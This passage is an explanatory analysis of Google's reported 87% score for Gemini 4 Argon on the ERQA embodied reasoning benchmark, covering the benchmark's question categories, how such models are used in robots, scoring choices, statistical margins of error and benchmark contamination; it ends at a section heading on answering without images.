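# Gemini 4 Argon's 87% on the ERQA embodied reasoning benchmark: what the score measures and what it says about robots

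## What Google claimed in October 2026

Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose AI model from Google. On 13 October 2026, the day it opened the model to the public, Google reported that Argon scores 87% on Embodied Reasoning Question Answering (ERQA), a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about images of physical scenes. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, released ERQA in March 2025 as a public benchmark, a fixed test that anyone can use to compare models. The score has drawn interest because robots need much the same understanding of objects and space as the questions require.

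Kanishka Rao (2026) made the claim in one sentence of *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, a post on Google's developer blog: "Using pure reasoning, Argon scores 87%, outperforming every other frontier model." ERQA has 400 questions, so 87% is about 348 correct answers.

"Pure reasoning" has no standard meaning, but it probably means that Argon answered from the images and its own reasoning, without running code or calling other software. A model with tools can crop or enlarge part of an image or measure a distance before it answers, so its score is not comparable to a score without tools. "Frontier model" is the industry's loose term for the most capable models at a given time. Nobody keeps an agreed list, so the claim depends on which models Google compared and when. Rao's "every other" can only cover models that existed in mid-October. Google Cloud's November release notes list three newer models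 in the same series: Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November) and Neon (18 November).

Rao, a principal software engineer, also presented the ERQA result in the post as visible evidence of a "step change in physical understanding" and linked that change to "accelerating progress toward physical AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Because Google itself connected the benchmark score to robots, it is fair to test that connection.

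### What Argon is and who could use it

Google first showed Argon on 30 September 2026. In that day's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described a frontier model for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. The description did not mention robots. Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that Google gave the model only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process, and promised wider access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

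Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published the same day, gives the model 53 points on the Intelligence Index, the outside testing firm's combined measure of model ability. This put Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. By that measure, Argon was at the frontier when it was released. But the individual results that Artificial Analysis highlighted concern office automation, command-line work and factual knowledge, so they don't directly support a claim about physical scenes.

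A second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced wider access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers from 13 October. Google made the model generally available that day through its API, the interface by which other people's software sends requests to a model. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*, described a consumer rollout limited to subscribers of the Google AI Pro and Ultra plans, through the Gemini app and the AI Mode of Google Search.

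The API matters most for checking the 87%, because it let outsiders put the public ERQA questions to Argon from the day Google published the score. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's change log, reports that Google deprecated Argon on 1 December and will send all API requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Any test that requests Argon through the API from then on will actually measure Carbon.

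"Argon for Robotics", in the title of Rao's post, is a use of the ordinary Gemini 4 Argon and not a separate product. The model that scored 87% is the same one that subscribers use for everyday questions. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of fact sheets on its models, places Argon under the Gemini heading with the other general models. A separate robotics heading covers Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 and their predecessors. Rao also calls Argon "general-purpose". Google does give special versions their own names. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the release on 13 October of Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, a variant for defensive security work, but list no robotics variant.

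This makes the claim more interesting than a similar one about a robotics model. Google already has a specialised line of models for embodied reasoning, Gemini Robotics-ER, and released the latest, ER 2, on 30 July 2026. If a general model outperforms every other model on a test of physical understanding, some of what robots need may come from general progress in AI, without special training. Whether it does depends on what the test measures and how a robot would use the model.

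### Embodied reasoning and the models that do it

Embodied reasoning means understanding objects, space, motion and actions well enough to act in a physical scene. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a robot reading a pressure gauge. The software must find the gauge in a camera image, perhaps taken from an awkward angle, tell the needle from the markings, and work out a value from the scale. If it misreads the gauge, the robot may close the wrong valve.

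ERQA tests embodied reasoning but not physical action. When Google DeepMind introduced the benchmark with its first Gemini Robotics models, it treated embodied reasoning as the first of two requirements for controlling a robot. A model also had to learn physical action, including what happens when surfaces touch and how things behave in motion. Google DeepMind expected fast, safe and dexterous control only from a model that had both.

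The same division separates two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Given a photograph of a cluttered worktop and asked which mug a robot arm could lift without knocking anything over, it might answer "the blue one, by the handle". Argon fits this description because Artificial Analysis lists its inputs as text, images, video and speech, and its output as text. The Gemini Robotics-ER models are also VLMs, despite their name, because they reason about a scene and do not move a robot's joints.

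A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Given the view from the robot's camera and the words "pick up the blue mug", it sends commands to the arm and gripper and updates them as new images arrive. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, is an example. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next generation of the family on 30 July 2026, with an emphasis on whole-body control and fine dexterity.

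ERQA suits a VLM because the questions are multiple-choice and need only a short text answer. A VLA is meant to output motion, and a multiple-choice answer can't show whether the robot's grip is too loose.

### Three ways to use such a model in a robot

A model that outputs only text can still be used in a robot as a planner, as a starting point for further training, or as a direct controller. A high ERQA score may matter much more for some of these uses than for others.

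As a planner, the VLM chooses each step of a task, and a VLA produces the robot's movements. If someone asks a robot to clear a table, the planner uses the request and a camera image to work out a list of steps, then sends the VLA a short instruction such as "pick up the plate". It then checks a new image. If the plate is still on the table, it can repeat the instruction; otherwise it sends the next one. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes the model in this role, as a high-level reasoning model that plans tasks, estimates progress, and can call a VLA, a web search or a developer's own functions.

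Google has since put much of its effort into checking the robot's actions. Google DeepMind (2026) lists directing tools and detecting success among the special skills of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how the model uses raw video to catch spills, slips and misalignments while an action is still under way. The API also lets developers make the model wait until the robot has finished a movement. This use most resembles ERQA, since the planner also answers questions about what an image shows. But even a perfect planner needs a competent VLA to carry out its instructions, because repeating an instruction to fetch a plate won't help if the gripper keeps dropping it.

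To make a VLA, developers copy the weights of a VLM, the numbers adjusted in training that store what the network has learned. They then continue the training on robot data, typically camera images together with the movements that a robot made at the time, until the network can output movements. This further training is usually called fine-tuning. Google DeepMind (2025) made both Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner, by fine-tuning models from the core Gemini family on different datasets for their different roles. Starting from a VLM helps because robot data is slow and expensive to collect, and a network that can already recognise mugs and interpret the word "upright" has less to learn from it.

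An ERQA score for a base model doesn't measure the robot model fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning changes the weights and may preserve, improve or weaken the base model's understanding. Google's current robot models are also probably not built on Argon. Gemini Robotics 2 came out two months before Google showed Argon to anyone. Google DeepMind refers readers to Gemini 3.5 Flash's model card for the limitations of the planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which suggests that the planner is built on that smaller, older model.

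When the VLM is the direct controller, it runs the robot without a VLA. This requires a harness, which is software that gives the model images, tools and commands and records what it does. The harness offers a set of motion primitives, which are ready-made robot commands such as "grasp at this point". The model receives a camera image and writes a command that specifies the position of the object, the height above the table and the angle of the gripper. Ordinary control software turns the command into joint movements, then the harness takes another picture and the cycle repeats. The model can also write a short program that combines several primitives and specifies what to do if one fails. Rao's post describes Argon working this way, for instance when it stands a fallen mug upright with a simple robot arm.

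In direct control, the model has to produce a position instead of choosing from a list of options, as it would in a multiple-choice test, and an error of two centimetres may mean a missed handle. But it can look again after each move and correct itself, which ERQA does not allow. It is also harder to tell how much of a success is due to the model, because the engineers who wrote the primitives have already solved part of the problem, and a well-designed harness, with a grid of coordinates drawn over the camera image, makes the rest easier.

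Rao also proposes using Argon for tasks that don't involve controlling a robot, such as building simulations from camera footage and labelling recordings of robots attempting tasks. This could speed up robot development.

### The two questions

Google's sentence raises two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether Argon leads on ERQA, which depends on which models were tested, under what conditions, and whether the gaps between their scores are larger than chance would produce. The second is what such a lead implies about robots. No ERQA result can settle that question. Answering it takes trials in which models plan for robots, control them or are used in training them, and a comparison of those results with the reasoning scores.

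In both cases it matters that Google made the benchmark as well as the model. It has used ERQA to present Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, then ER 2, and now Argon. Mills, writing about Argon's launch in general and not about ERQA, noted that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks. He also cited a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests, a report Google called inaccurate. Google's authorship of ERQA gives little reason to doubt the count of right answers, since the questions are public and other laboratories can run them on their own models. The choice of questions is more of a concern. Google DeepMind decided which skills would stand for embodied reasoning, and Google's model developers have had since March 2025 to train for those skills, which they could do without showing Argon any of the test questions.

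## What ERQA asks

ERQA's questions are short and practical, for example which way to turn a dial or where a robot's gripper will end up. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind introduced the benchmark in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the paper on the first Gemini Robotics models. The team believed that existing tests of VLMs mostly covered separate skills, such as recognising, counting or locating objects, and neglected the wider set of abilities a robot needs to act.

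The team labelled all 400 questions by hand. Some of the images come from older datasets, but the questions are new. Each question has up to four options, and the model answers with a single letter. EvalScope's *ERQA*, the documentation of an open-source testing toolkit, gives an average text length of 289 characters, including the options and the answering instructions. With so little text, the model has to get most of what it needs from the images.

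About 112 of the questions (28%) have more than one image. EvalScope counts 630 images in all, with up to 16 for a single question, so multi-image questions average about three images each. The Gemini Robotics Team found that these questions tend to be harder, because the model has to match what it sees across images.

### The categories

*Gemini Robotics* gives the number of questions in each category but doesn't define the categories. The descriptions in the table are rough inferences from the published examples and from the rules in *Maestro* (2026), a paper on software that passes each question to a suitable model. Those rules sort ERQA questions by their wording. For example, "path" or "arrow" suggests trajectory reasoning, and "same part" or "another view" suggests multi-view reasoning.

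| Category | Questions | Share | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 84 | 21.0% | Where things are in relation to each other or to the camera, such as which is nearest or what is inside what |
| Action reasoning | 72 | 18.0% | Which movement would bring about a stated result, such as a turn, a shift or an alignment |
| Trajectory reasoning | 66 | 16.5% | Where a path leads, or which path would do the job |
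| State estimation | 55 | 13.8% | What condition an object, a robot or a task is in, such as whether a lid is on |
| Task reasoning | 38 | 9.5% | What a person or robot is trying to do, or how far the task has got |
| Multi-view reasoning | 37 | 9.3% | How the contents of several images correspond |
| Pointing | 34 | 8.5% | Which dot, arrow or label marks the right object or part |
| Other | 14 | 3.5% | Various |

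Spatial, action and trajectory reasoning together make up 222 questions, more than half of the benchmark. Multi-view reasoning has 37 questions, so at least 70 of the multi-image questions are in other categories.

The categories overlap. One sample question in *Gemini Robotics* is about how a person should move a wrench to get it ready to turn the nearest hex screw. The question seems to be about action, but it also depends on finding the right screw. A model that picks the wrong one will probably get the direction wrong too, and its answer won't show whether it misidentified the screw or misjudged the movement.

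"Pointing" is a slightly misleading name, since the model doesn't have to point at anything. *RynnUnify* (2026), a paper on a robot model of the same name, reproduces an ERQA question whose picture already has coloured dots on it. The model being tested only has to pick the dot on the handle of a wrench.

The categories differ so much in size that an overall score can hide a serious weakness in one of the smaller ones. A model that scores 87% gets 52 questions wrong, and those could include all 37 multi-view questions. There is no evidence that Argon has such a weakness, but the overall score isn't enough to rule it out.

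### Some questions worked through

*Gemini Robotics* explains two questions in full. One is a trajectory question about a robot gripper, a soda can and a small set of wooden steps. A yellow line starts at a green circle around the can, rises, bends towards the steps and ends at a purple circle on the first step. The model has to choose what will happen if the gripper follows the line: the robot puts the can on the steps (A), moves it in front of the steps (B), moves it to the very top of the steps (C), or picks it up and moves it up (D).

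Only A matches where the line ends. B would be right if the line stopped short of the steps, and C if it reached the top one. D correctly describes the line's initial upward movement but omits the rest of the path. Depth is the difficult part, because the line is drawn flat on the image and the purple circle could in principle mark a spot on the step or in the air in front of it. Choosing between the two requires using the rest of the scene.

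The other question shows three dials, one above the other. The lines on the top two point straight up, and the line on the bottom one points left. The model must choose how the bottom dial has to move to match: half a turn clockwise, a quarter turn anticlockwise, a quarter turn clockwise, or not at all. A quarter turn clockwise would point the line up, so the answer is C. This takes little knowledge of the world, but the model has to read three small lines correctly and work out how one of them would rotate. Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Google's best model for complex tasks at the time, got both questions wrong when it answered immediately and right when it reasoned first.

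Some questions depend more on knowing what people and robots usually do. *Maestro* reproduces one about two robot arms near a glass jar and a green cup. The model had to choose whether the arms were trying to pour from the cup, push the jar, close the jar with a black lid, or pick up the cup. It chose closing the jar, because the jar was open, the lid was nearby and one arm seemed to be reaching for the lid. A still image can't show movement, so the model inferred the arms' purpose from how the objects were arranged. The same picture could have been taken just after the robot removed the lid.

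ERQA's multi-image questions require the model to match things across images. *RynnUnify* prints a simple example of this kind of question but doesn't name the benchmark it belongs to, so it may not be from ERQA. Two images show the same office, and the question is how the camera turned between them. The model has to find things that appear in both images and compare their positions. If the camera had turned left, the furniture would have shifted to the right, and if it had tilted down, more of the floor would have come into view. The second image shows more of the ceiling, so the camera tilted up. A robot with a camera on its head or wrist needs this skill all the time, because otherwise it could mistake its own movement for movement in the room.

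### Where the pictures come from

The Gemini Robotics Team took some of the photographs itself and drew the rest from five datasets. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines robot recordings from many laboratories, mostly of arms handling objects on tables and in kitchens. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) data shows people demonstrating tasks with a hand-held gripper. A camera on the gripper gives a view close to that of a camera on a robot's wrist.

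MECCANO, HoloAssist and EGTEA Gaze+ contain video from cameras worn by people as they worked. In MECCANO, the wearers build a toy motorbike from small parts. In HoloAssist, they assemble furniture or operate appliances and other devices while an instructor guides them, and in EGTEA Gaze+ they cook. These datasets supply images of tools, screws, drawers and cluttered worktops, but they show human hands rather than robot grippers. A model can correctly identify what a hand is doing in a drawer and still misjudge whether a two-fingered gripper would fit.

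Outside groups describe ERQA's images differently. EvalScope describes them as first-person views of robots handling objects. BAAI FlagEval, the model-testing team of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published *ERQA+*, a paper on a rival benchmark, in 2025. The paper objects that most of ERQA's images show general scenes such as streets and only a few have a first-person view. *Seeing Across Views*, a 2025 paper on spatial reasoning in robotic scenes, describes ERQA as set in simulated environments.

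The last description is hard to reconcile with the listed sources, which are recordings of real robots and people. BAAI FlagEval's objection also fits the borrowed datasets poorly, but it could be true of the team's own photographs. *Gemini Robotics* doesn't give the number of images from each source, so the list doesn't show how much of ERQA looks like the view from a robot. At least some questions use ordinary scenes. One sample question asks which of several arrows points to the nearest of four sinks.

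### What the format leaves out

Multiple-choice questions about still images are easy to use, and every model gets exactly the same test. They also separate reasoning from movement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for this separation in *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training*. When a robot fails at a task, it is often unclear whether it misunderstood the scene or understood it and moved badly. Questions alone can isolate the misunderstanding, but they leave out several things a robot has to deal with.

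Contact forces are one thing ERQA leaves out. The correct answer about the soda can assumes that the gripper will hold the can and release it in the right place. The picture doesn't show how hard to squeeze the can, how heavy it is or whether it is wet. The wrench question stops when the wrench is ready to turn the screw, just before force begins to matter.

ERQA also doesn't test timing. *RynnUnify* reproduces another ERQA question in which a person is holding a box, and the model must choose the arrow that best matches the path one corner would take if the hands let go. The arrow shows the direction of the fall but not its speed, and a robot would need both to catch the box. The score also doesn't account for how long the model takes to answer, although a planner that needs half a minute to recognize that a cup is tipping over would be too slow for a robot to respond in time.

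In ERQA, a model chooses from listed answers and doesn't have to carry out or specify a movement. In one sample question, it must pick which of four coloured paths a zipper should follow to start closing a suitcase. A robot's software would have to come up with the path itself. The tests in *RynnUnify* suggest how different the two abilities can be. When told to reply with only the letter, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46.2% on ERQA and RynnBrain-8B, a model trained for robot tasks, scored 46.8%. On Where2Place, where a model must give the coordinates of a suitable spot for an object, RynnBrain-8B scored 75.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3.3. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliarity with the coordinate format rather than poor spatial understanding, but a robot needs usable coordinates either way.

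ERQA's largest omission is probably feedback. The model's answer to one question has no effect on the next, which is about a different scene. On a robot, each action changes what the camera sees next, so the model has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If the gripper knocks the can behind the steps, the model faces a harder scene than the one it started with.

ERQA tests some of the understanding a model needs to control a robot, such as recognising where objects are, but it doesn't test whether the model can control one. In another part of *Gemini Robotics*, Gemini 2.0 controlled a pair of robot arms by writing code. Its instructions gave the size of the table, the reach of each arm and the gripper's maximum opening, 6.5 centimetres. After each step, the model received a new image and the robot's current state, compared the result with its plan, and made a new plan if they didn't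 match. To find out whether a grasp had worked, it checked the distance between the closed fingers, which was zero if they were holding nothing.

### What later benchmarks added

Several groups have since built broader tests. Two of these tests have similar names, so their results are easy to confuse. Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research built ERQA-Plus, and BAAI FlagEval built ERQA+.

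*ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) keeps all 630 of ERQA's images, adds 81 from other datasets, and has 1,766 new questions about the combined set. It divides the questions into 12 types instead of ERQA's eight categories. Some of the types, such as inferring intentions, planning a route or working out who plays which role in a shared task, have no separate category in ERQA. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that two models answered correctly. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking is a general VLM and had the best overall score in the study. RoboBrain2.5-8B is a model trained for robotics and has about a quarter as many weights.

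| ERQA-Plus question type | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | RoboBrain2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Objects and their properties | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Order of events in time | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Recognising actions | 85.9% | 80.6% |
| Inferring intentions | 92.1% | 79.0% |
| Steps of a procedure | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Attention and roles | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Layout of a scene | 82.1% | 77.6% |
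| Planning a path | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Function of objects and places | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Predicting events | 86.8% | 76.3% |
| General knowledge of the world | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| **All questions** | **83.4%** | **80.8%** |

The overall scores are close, but the models have different weaknesses. Yang and Fernando's most significant finding, in their view, is that the smaller model, RoboBrain2.5-8B, leads on questions about time and path planning, which they attribute to its robotics training. But the finding is based on very few questions. Every model's score on these two types is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each type has only 15 questions. If so, RoboBrain2.5-8B answered 11 of the time questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking answered seven, and the lead on path planning was also four questions. Yang and Fernando also advise caution about the rarer question types.

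ERQA-Plus scores are not comparable to Argon's 87% on ERQA. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model, scored 81.9% on ERQA-Plus but only 41.8% on the original ERQA when BAAI FlagEval tested it. The two benchmarks share nearly all their pictures, so the ERQA-Plus questions must be much easier. One likely reason is that a model, GPT-4o, wrote and revised them. Gemini 3 Pro graded their quality, but its grades agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, with a correlation of 0.42.

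Questions about several images can easily go wrong. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a question about what happens to some candies over a sequence of four images, but the images were out of order. The first showed the candies pouring out, and the last showed them still in the cup. GPT-4o revised the question twice, and Gemini 3 Pro gave all three versions 3 out of 10 because the answer to each depended on which image came first.

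Other questions do reveal mistakes that would matter for a robot. In one picture a robot faces the camera, and the question is which object is closest to the robot's left side. The answer is the cup on the right of the image, because the robot's left is the viewer's right. Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and RoboBrain2.5-8B all chose the can on the left. A robot that made this mistake when a person facing it said "the one on my left" would pick up the wrong thing. But ERQA-Plus relies on still images, and Yang and Fernando state that it doesn't test execution or control with feedback.

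BAAI FlagEval was more concerned with difficulty. It objected that many ERQA questions have only two options, typically yes and no, which makes guessing easier, and that models may have been trained on the older images. Its annotators wrote 800 questions about frames from recent first-person videos. Only 35% are multiple-choice, and others require the model to put objects in order, match items across views or count.

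Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in that study, scored 66.0% on ERQA and 57.3% on ERQA+. Its results varied widely by type of question, from 83.0% on matching several views to 37.9% on judging relative distance and 34.8% on navigation, which had only 23 questions. The models often judged distance from an object's position in the flat image rather than its place in the room. Small models fell much further than large ones, with GPT-5-Nano dropping from 45.8% on ERQA to 19.3% on ERQA+. Some of that drop comes from how BAAI FlagEval selected the questions, since it kept a question only if at least two of six smaller models had got it wrong.

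The closest attempt to fill the gap on error recovery is the Embodied Reasoning Intelligence Quotient (ERIQ). Liu and colleagues released it in December 2025 and compared it with the performance of robot models. It has 6,052 questions from real robot trials in more than 100 task scenarios, set in homes, restaurants, supermarkets, industrial sites and offices. Almost half of the questions use a sequence of images or mixed images and text. Besides spatial perception and planning, ERIQ covers human intentions and errors. According to the ERIQ paper, ERQA does not fully cover either.

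The questions about errors cover whether a mistake has occurred, what kind it is, and how to fix it. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 67.1% of the questions on spotting a mistake, 90.5% on classifying one and 87.6% on choosing a remedy. Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap, with 37.1%, 84.5% and 83.8%. Spotting mistakes matters for a planner because a model that doesn't notice a dropped plate can't choose what to do about it. Liu and colleagues call ERIQ a closed-loop benchmark, meaning it covers acting, seeing the result and correcting course. But the trials are recordings, so the model chooses a remedy from a list and no robot tries it out.

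## How an ERQA score is produced and how far to trust it

An ERQA score is the percentage of the 400 multiple-choice questions on which the model's answer matches the answer key. Whoever runs the test has to make several decisions first, some of which can change the score by five or ten points.

### From question to percentage

The testing software sends the model a question and its images. The question's text already includes an instruction about how to answer. In the sample that EvalScope prints, the instruction is to "answer directly with only the letter of the correct option and nothing else". By default, EvalScope runs the test zero-shot, so the model sees no worked examples first. The images range from 200 by 150 pixels to 3,072 by 4,080, and software that shrinks the largest ones could affect the result by blurring a thin arrow or the line on a dial.

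Next, the software has to find the letter in the reply, which is easy if the reply is just "C". But if the model discusses options A and B before choosing C, a program that takes the first letter it finds will record the wrong choice. Yang and Fernando, testing models on ERQA-Plus, told them to output only a letter and extracted it with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. For ERQA+, BAAI FlagEval asked for a closing line beginning "Final Answer:", which lets the model write an explanation of any length first.

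Some replies contain no usable letter. A tester can count them as wrong or leave them out, and the choice slightly changes the score. *Seeing Across Views* reports a score of 43.11% on ERQA for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model. No whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives that figure, but 172 out of 399 does, so the score may leave out one question. An average over several runs could also explain it.

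Finally, the software compares each letter with the key and calculates the percentage that match. Every question is worth a quarter of a percentage point, whatever its category. Argon's 87% means 348 correct answers if the figure is exact, or 346 to 349 if it was rounded.

A model guessing at random would score between 25% and 50% on ERQA, because questions have at most four options and many have only two. The expected score would be about 31% if a quarter of the questions had two options and the rest had four, or 37.5% if half had two and half had four. The exact chance level depends on how many questions have only two options, which BAAI FlagEval doesn't report.

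The weakest published scores are in this range. Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, scored 36.0% in BAAI FlagEval's tests, which may be little better than guessing. Correcting for guessing lowers a strong model's score by less. If chance is 35% and a model guesses at random on any question it can't solve, a score of 87% means that it can solve about 80% of the questions.

### How much the prompt matters

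*Gemini Robotics* provides the best evidence on testing choices. In February 2025 the team ran five models on ERQA twice. In one run the models chose an option directly. In the other, the team used chain-of-thought prompting, adding two sentences to the end of each question to tell the models to "reason step by step about the answer, and show your work" before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Extra correct answers |
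|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 50.3% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.3% | 54.8% | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 40.5% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 50.5% | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5% | 45.8% | 41 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more than ten points even though the images, the answer key and the models' weights stayed the same, probably because a model that writes out its steps can use each one in the next. On the question about the wrench, for instance, it can first decide which screw is nearest and then work out the direction, whereas a model that has to give a letter immediately must do both at once.

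The prompt also changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last when the models answered directly, but it beat GPT-4o mini by 21 questions when both reasoned first. Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning beat the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental without it. A developer could therefore make a weaker model look stronger than a rival by prompting the two differently.

All ten scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which suggests that each comes from a single run. Chance could explain much of the gain in either GPT model, but all five models are unlikely to have improved by luck.

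Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46.2% when told to reply with only the letter of its answer. It might score much higher if allowed to reason first, so the 46.2% is a poor comparison for Argon's 87%.

### What "pure reasoning" probably means

Rao doesn't define "pure reasoning", which could describe several settings. Argon almost certainly reasoned before answering, because current models usually write out their reasoning first, without any special prompt. Developers can choose how much reasoning a model does, and the amount affects the score, but Rao doesn't give the setting used for the 87%. Artificial Analysis ran Argon at "high", the top setting available, on its Intelligence Index. Argon produced an average of 62,000 output tokens (pieces of words) per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra at its own top setting. Argon probably used far fewer tokens on ERQA, because most of the Index's tasks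 are much longer than an ERQA question.

The image tools that "pure reasoning" probably rules out can improve a model's results considerably. Graesser and Xu describe agentic vision, a feature that lets a Gemini model zoom in on part of an image, mark points on it and run code to estimate proportions. It raised Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's success rate at reading gauges and other instruments from 86% to 93%, which halved the errors. Google disclosed that it had switched the feature off for that model's other published tests, and "pure reasoning" is probably a less precise way of saying the same thing.

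It presumably rules out web search too. This matters because ERQA's answer key is on the web, so a model with a search tool could find the answers without looking at the pictures.

Readers can't tell from the phrase "pure reasoning" how many attempts Argon had at each question. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can answer A on one run and C on the next. A tester can take a single attempt, average the scores from several runs, or let the model answer several times and keep the most common letter. The last method, called majority voting, usually raises the score. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, a majority of five attempts will be right about 84% of the time.

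Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds would raise the score much more. On a question with two options, random guessing has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three tries. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each with the images removed. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time.

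There is no sign that Google counted Argon's answers this way, and its usual practice is stricter. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, the model card for an earlier model, specifies single attempts without majority voting unless otherwise indicated. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also specifies single attempts, and adds that Google averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variation. ERQA has 400 questions, so it might well count as small. If Google followed the same practice with Argon, the 87% is either the result of one run or the average of several.

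### The margin of error

Even if every setting were known, the score would have a margin of error, because the team could have written a different 400 questions. The usual calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, which gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Argon this is √(0.87 × 0.13/400), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 84% to 90%.

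The team didn't choose its questions at random, so this interval is only a rough guide. It also doesn't account for leaked answers or mistakes in the answer key, which could push the score in one direction. The margin is much wider for a single category. A score near 87% on the 34 pointing questions would have a standard error of almost six points.

Argon's score can also vary between runs on the same 400 questions, which is a separate and smaller source of uncertainty. Suppose Argon always gets 320 questions right, always gets 24 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 56. It would average 348 correct answers, or 87%, and a typical run would differ from that by about four questions, or one percentage point. Averaging many runs would remove most of this variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

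### Comparing two models on the same questions

If a rival got 336 questions right (84%), 12 fewer than Argon, the two models' 95% confidence intervals would overlap a great deal. If each model had answered a separate set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a three-point lead could easily be due to chance.

But both models answer the same questions, so a better comparison is possible. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and one model's lead over the other would typically be about the square root of the number of such questions. McNemar's test divides the actual lead by that square root to get a statistic called z. Statisticians usually treat a z above 1.96 as evidence of a real difference.

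How strong the evidence from a 12-question lead is depends on how many questions only one of the two models answered correctly. If there are 40 such questions, the leader got 26 of them right and the other model got 14. Then z is 12/√40, or about 1.9, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. If there are only 20, the split is 16 to 4, z is about 2.7, and the probability falls to about 1%.

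The same three-point lead can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, and a reader needs each model's answer to every question to tell which. When a developer compares its model with many rivals, the model in first place is also more likely than the others to have had a lucky run.

### Leaked answers

Google DeepMind put ERQA online 19 months before it announced Argon's score. AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text and images from the web, so any recent model's training data could contain ERQA questions and answers, even if no one intended it. This is called contamination. Papers that reprint the questions create more copies. The images ERQA took from older public datasets were available even earlier, though a model that has seen a photograph in training doesn't necessarily know the answer to a new question about it.

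*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much contamination can raise scores. In one experiment, a small language model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six text benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Another copy, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all the test questions, averaged 53.3%. The gain varied widely between benchmarks. The score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but the score on AMC23, another competition, didn't change.

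A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2%, higher than both others. A big improvement can therefore come from leaked questions or better training, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

Developers can search their training data for leaked benchmark material. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, describes how the company checked data from the later stages of training against 30 benchmarks. Besides direct copies, Nvidia looked for paraphrases and leaked answers, which a simple text search can miss. It found material matching 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total, across 22 of the benchmarks. It removed about 20,700 training examples, roughly 0.09% of the data.

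If 6% of ERQA had leaked in the same way, 24 questions would be affected. A model that could score 85% without the leak would get about 20 of them right anyway, so the leak would add around four correct answers, or one point. It would add more if the leaked questions were unusually hard, and much more if the whole benchmark had leaked. A small leak can't explain most of an 87% score, but it could affect which model ranks first.

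Rao reports the 87% without mentioning such a search, and nobody appears to have published a contamination test of ERQA itself. The clearest test would compare a model's ERQA score with its score on new questions of the same type and difficulty. BAAI FlagEval wrote the new questions in ERQA+ partly for this reason but deliberately made them harder, so the lower scores on ERQA+ don't show that ERQA has leaked.

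### Answering without the images

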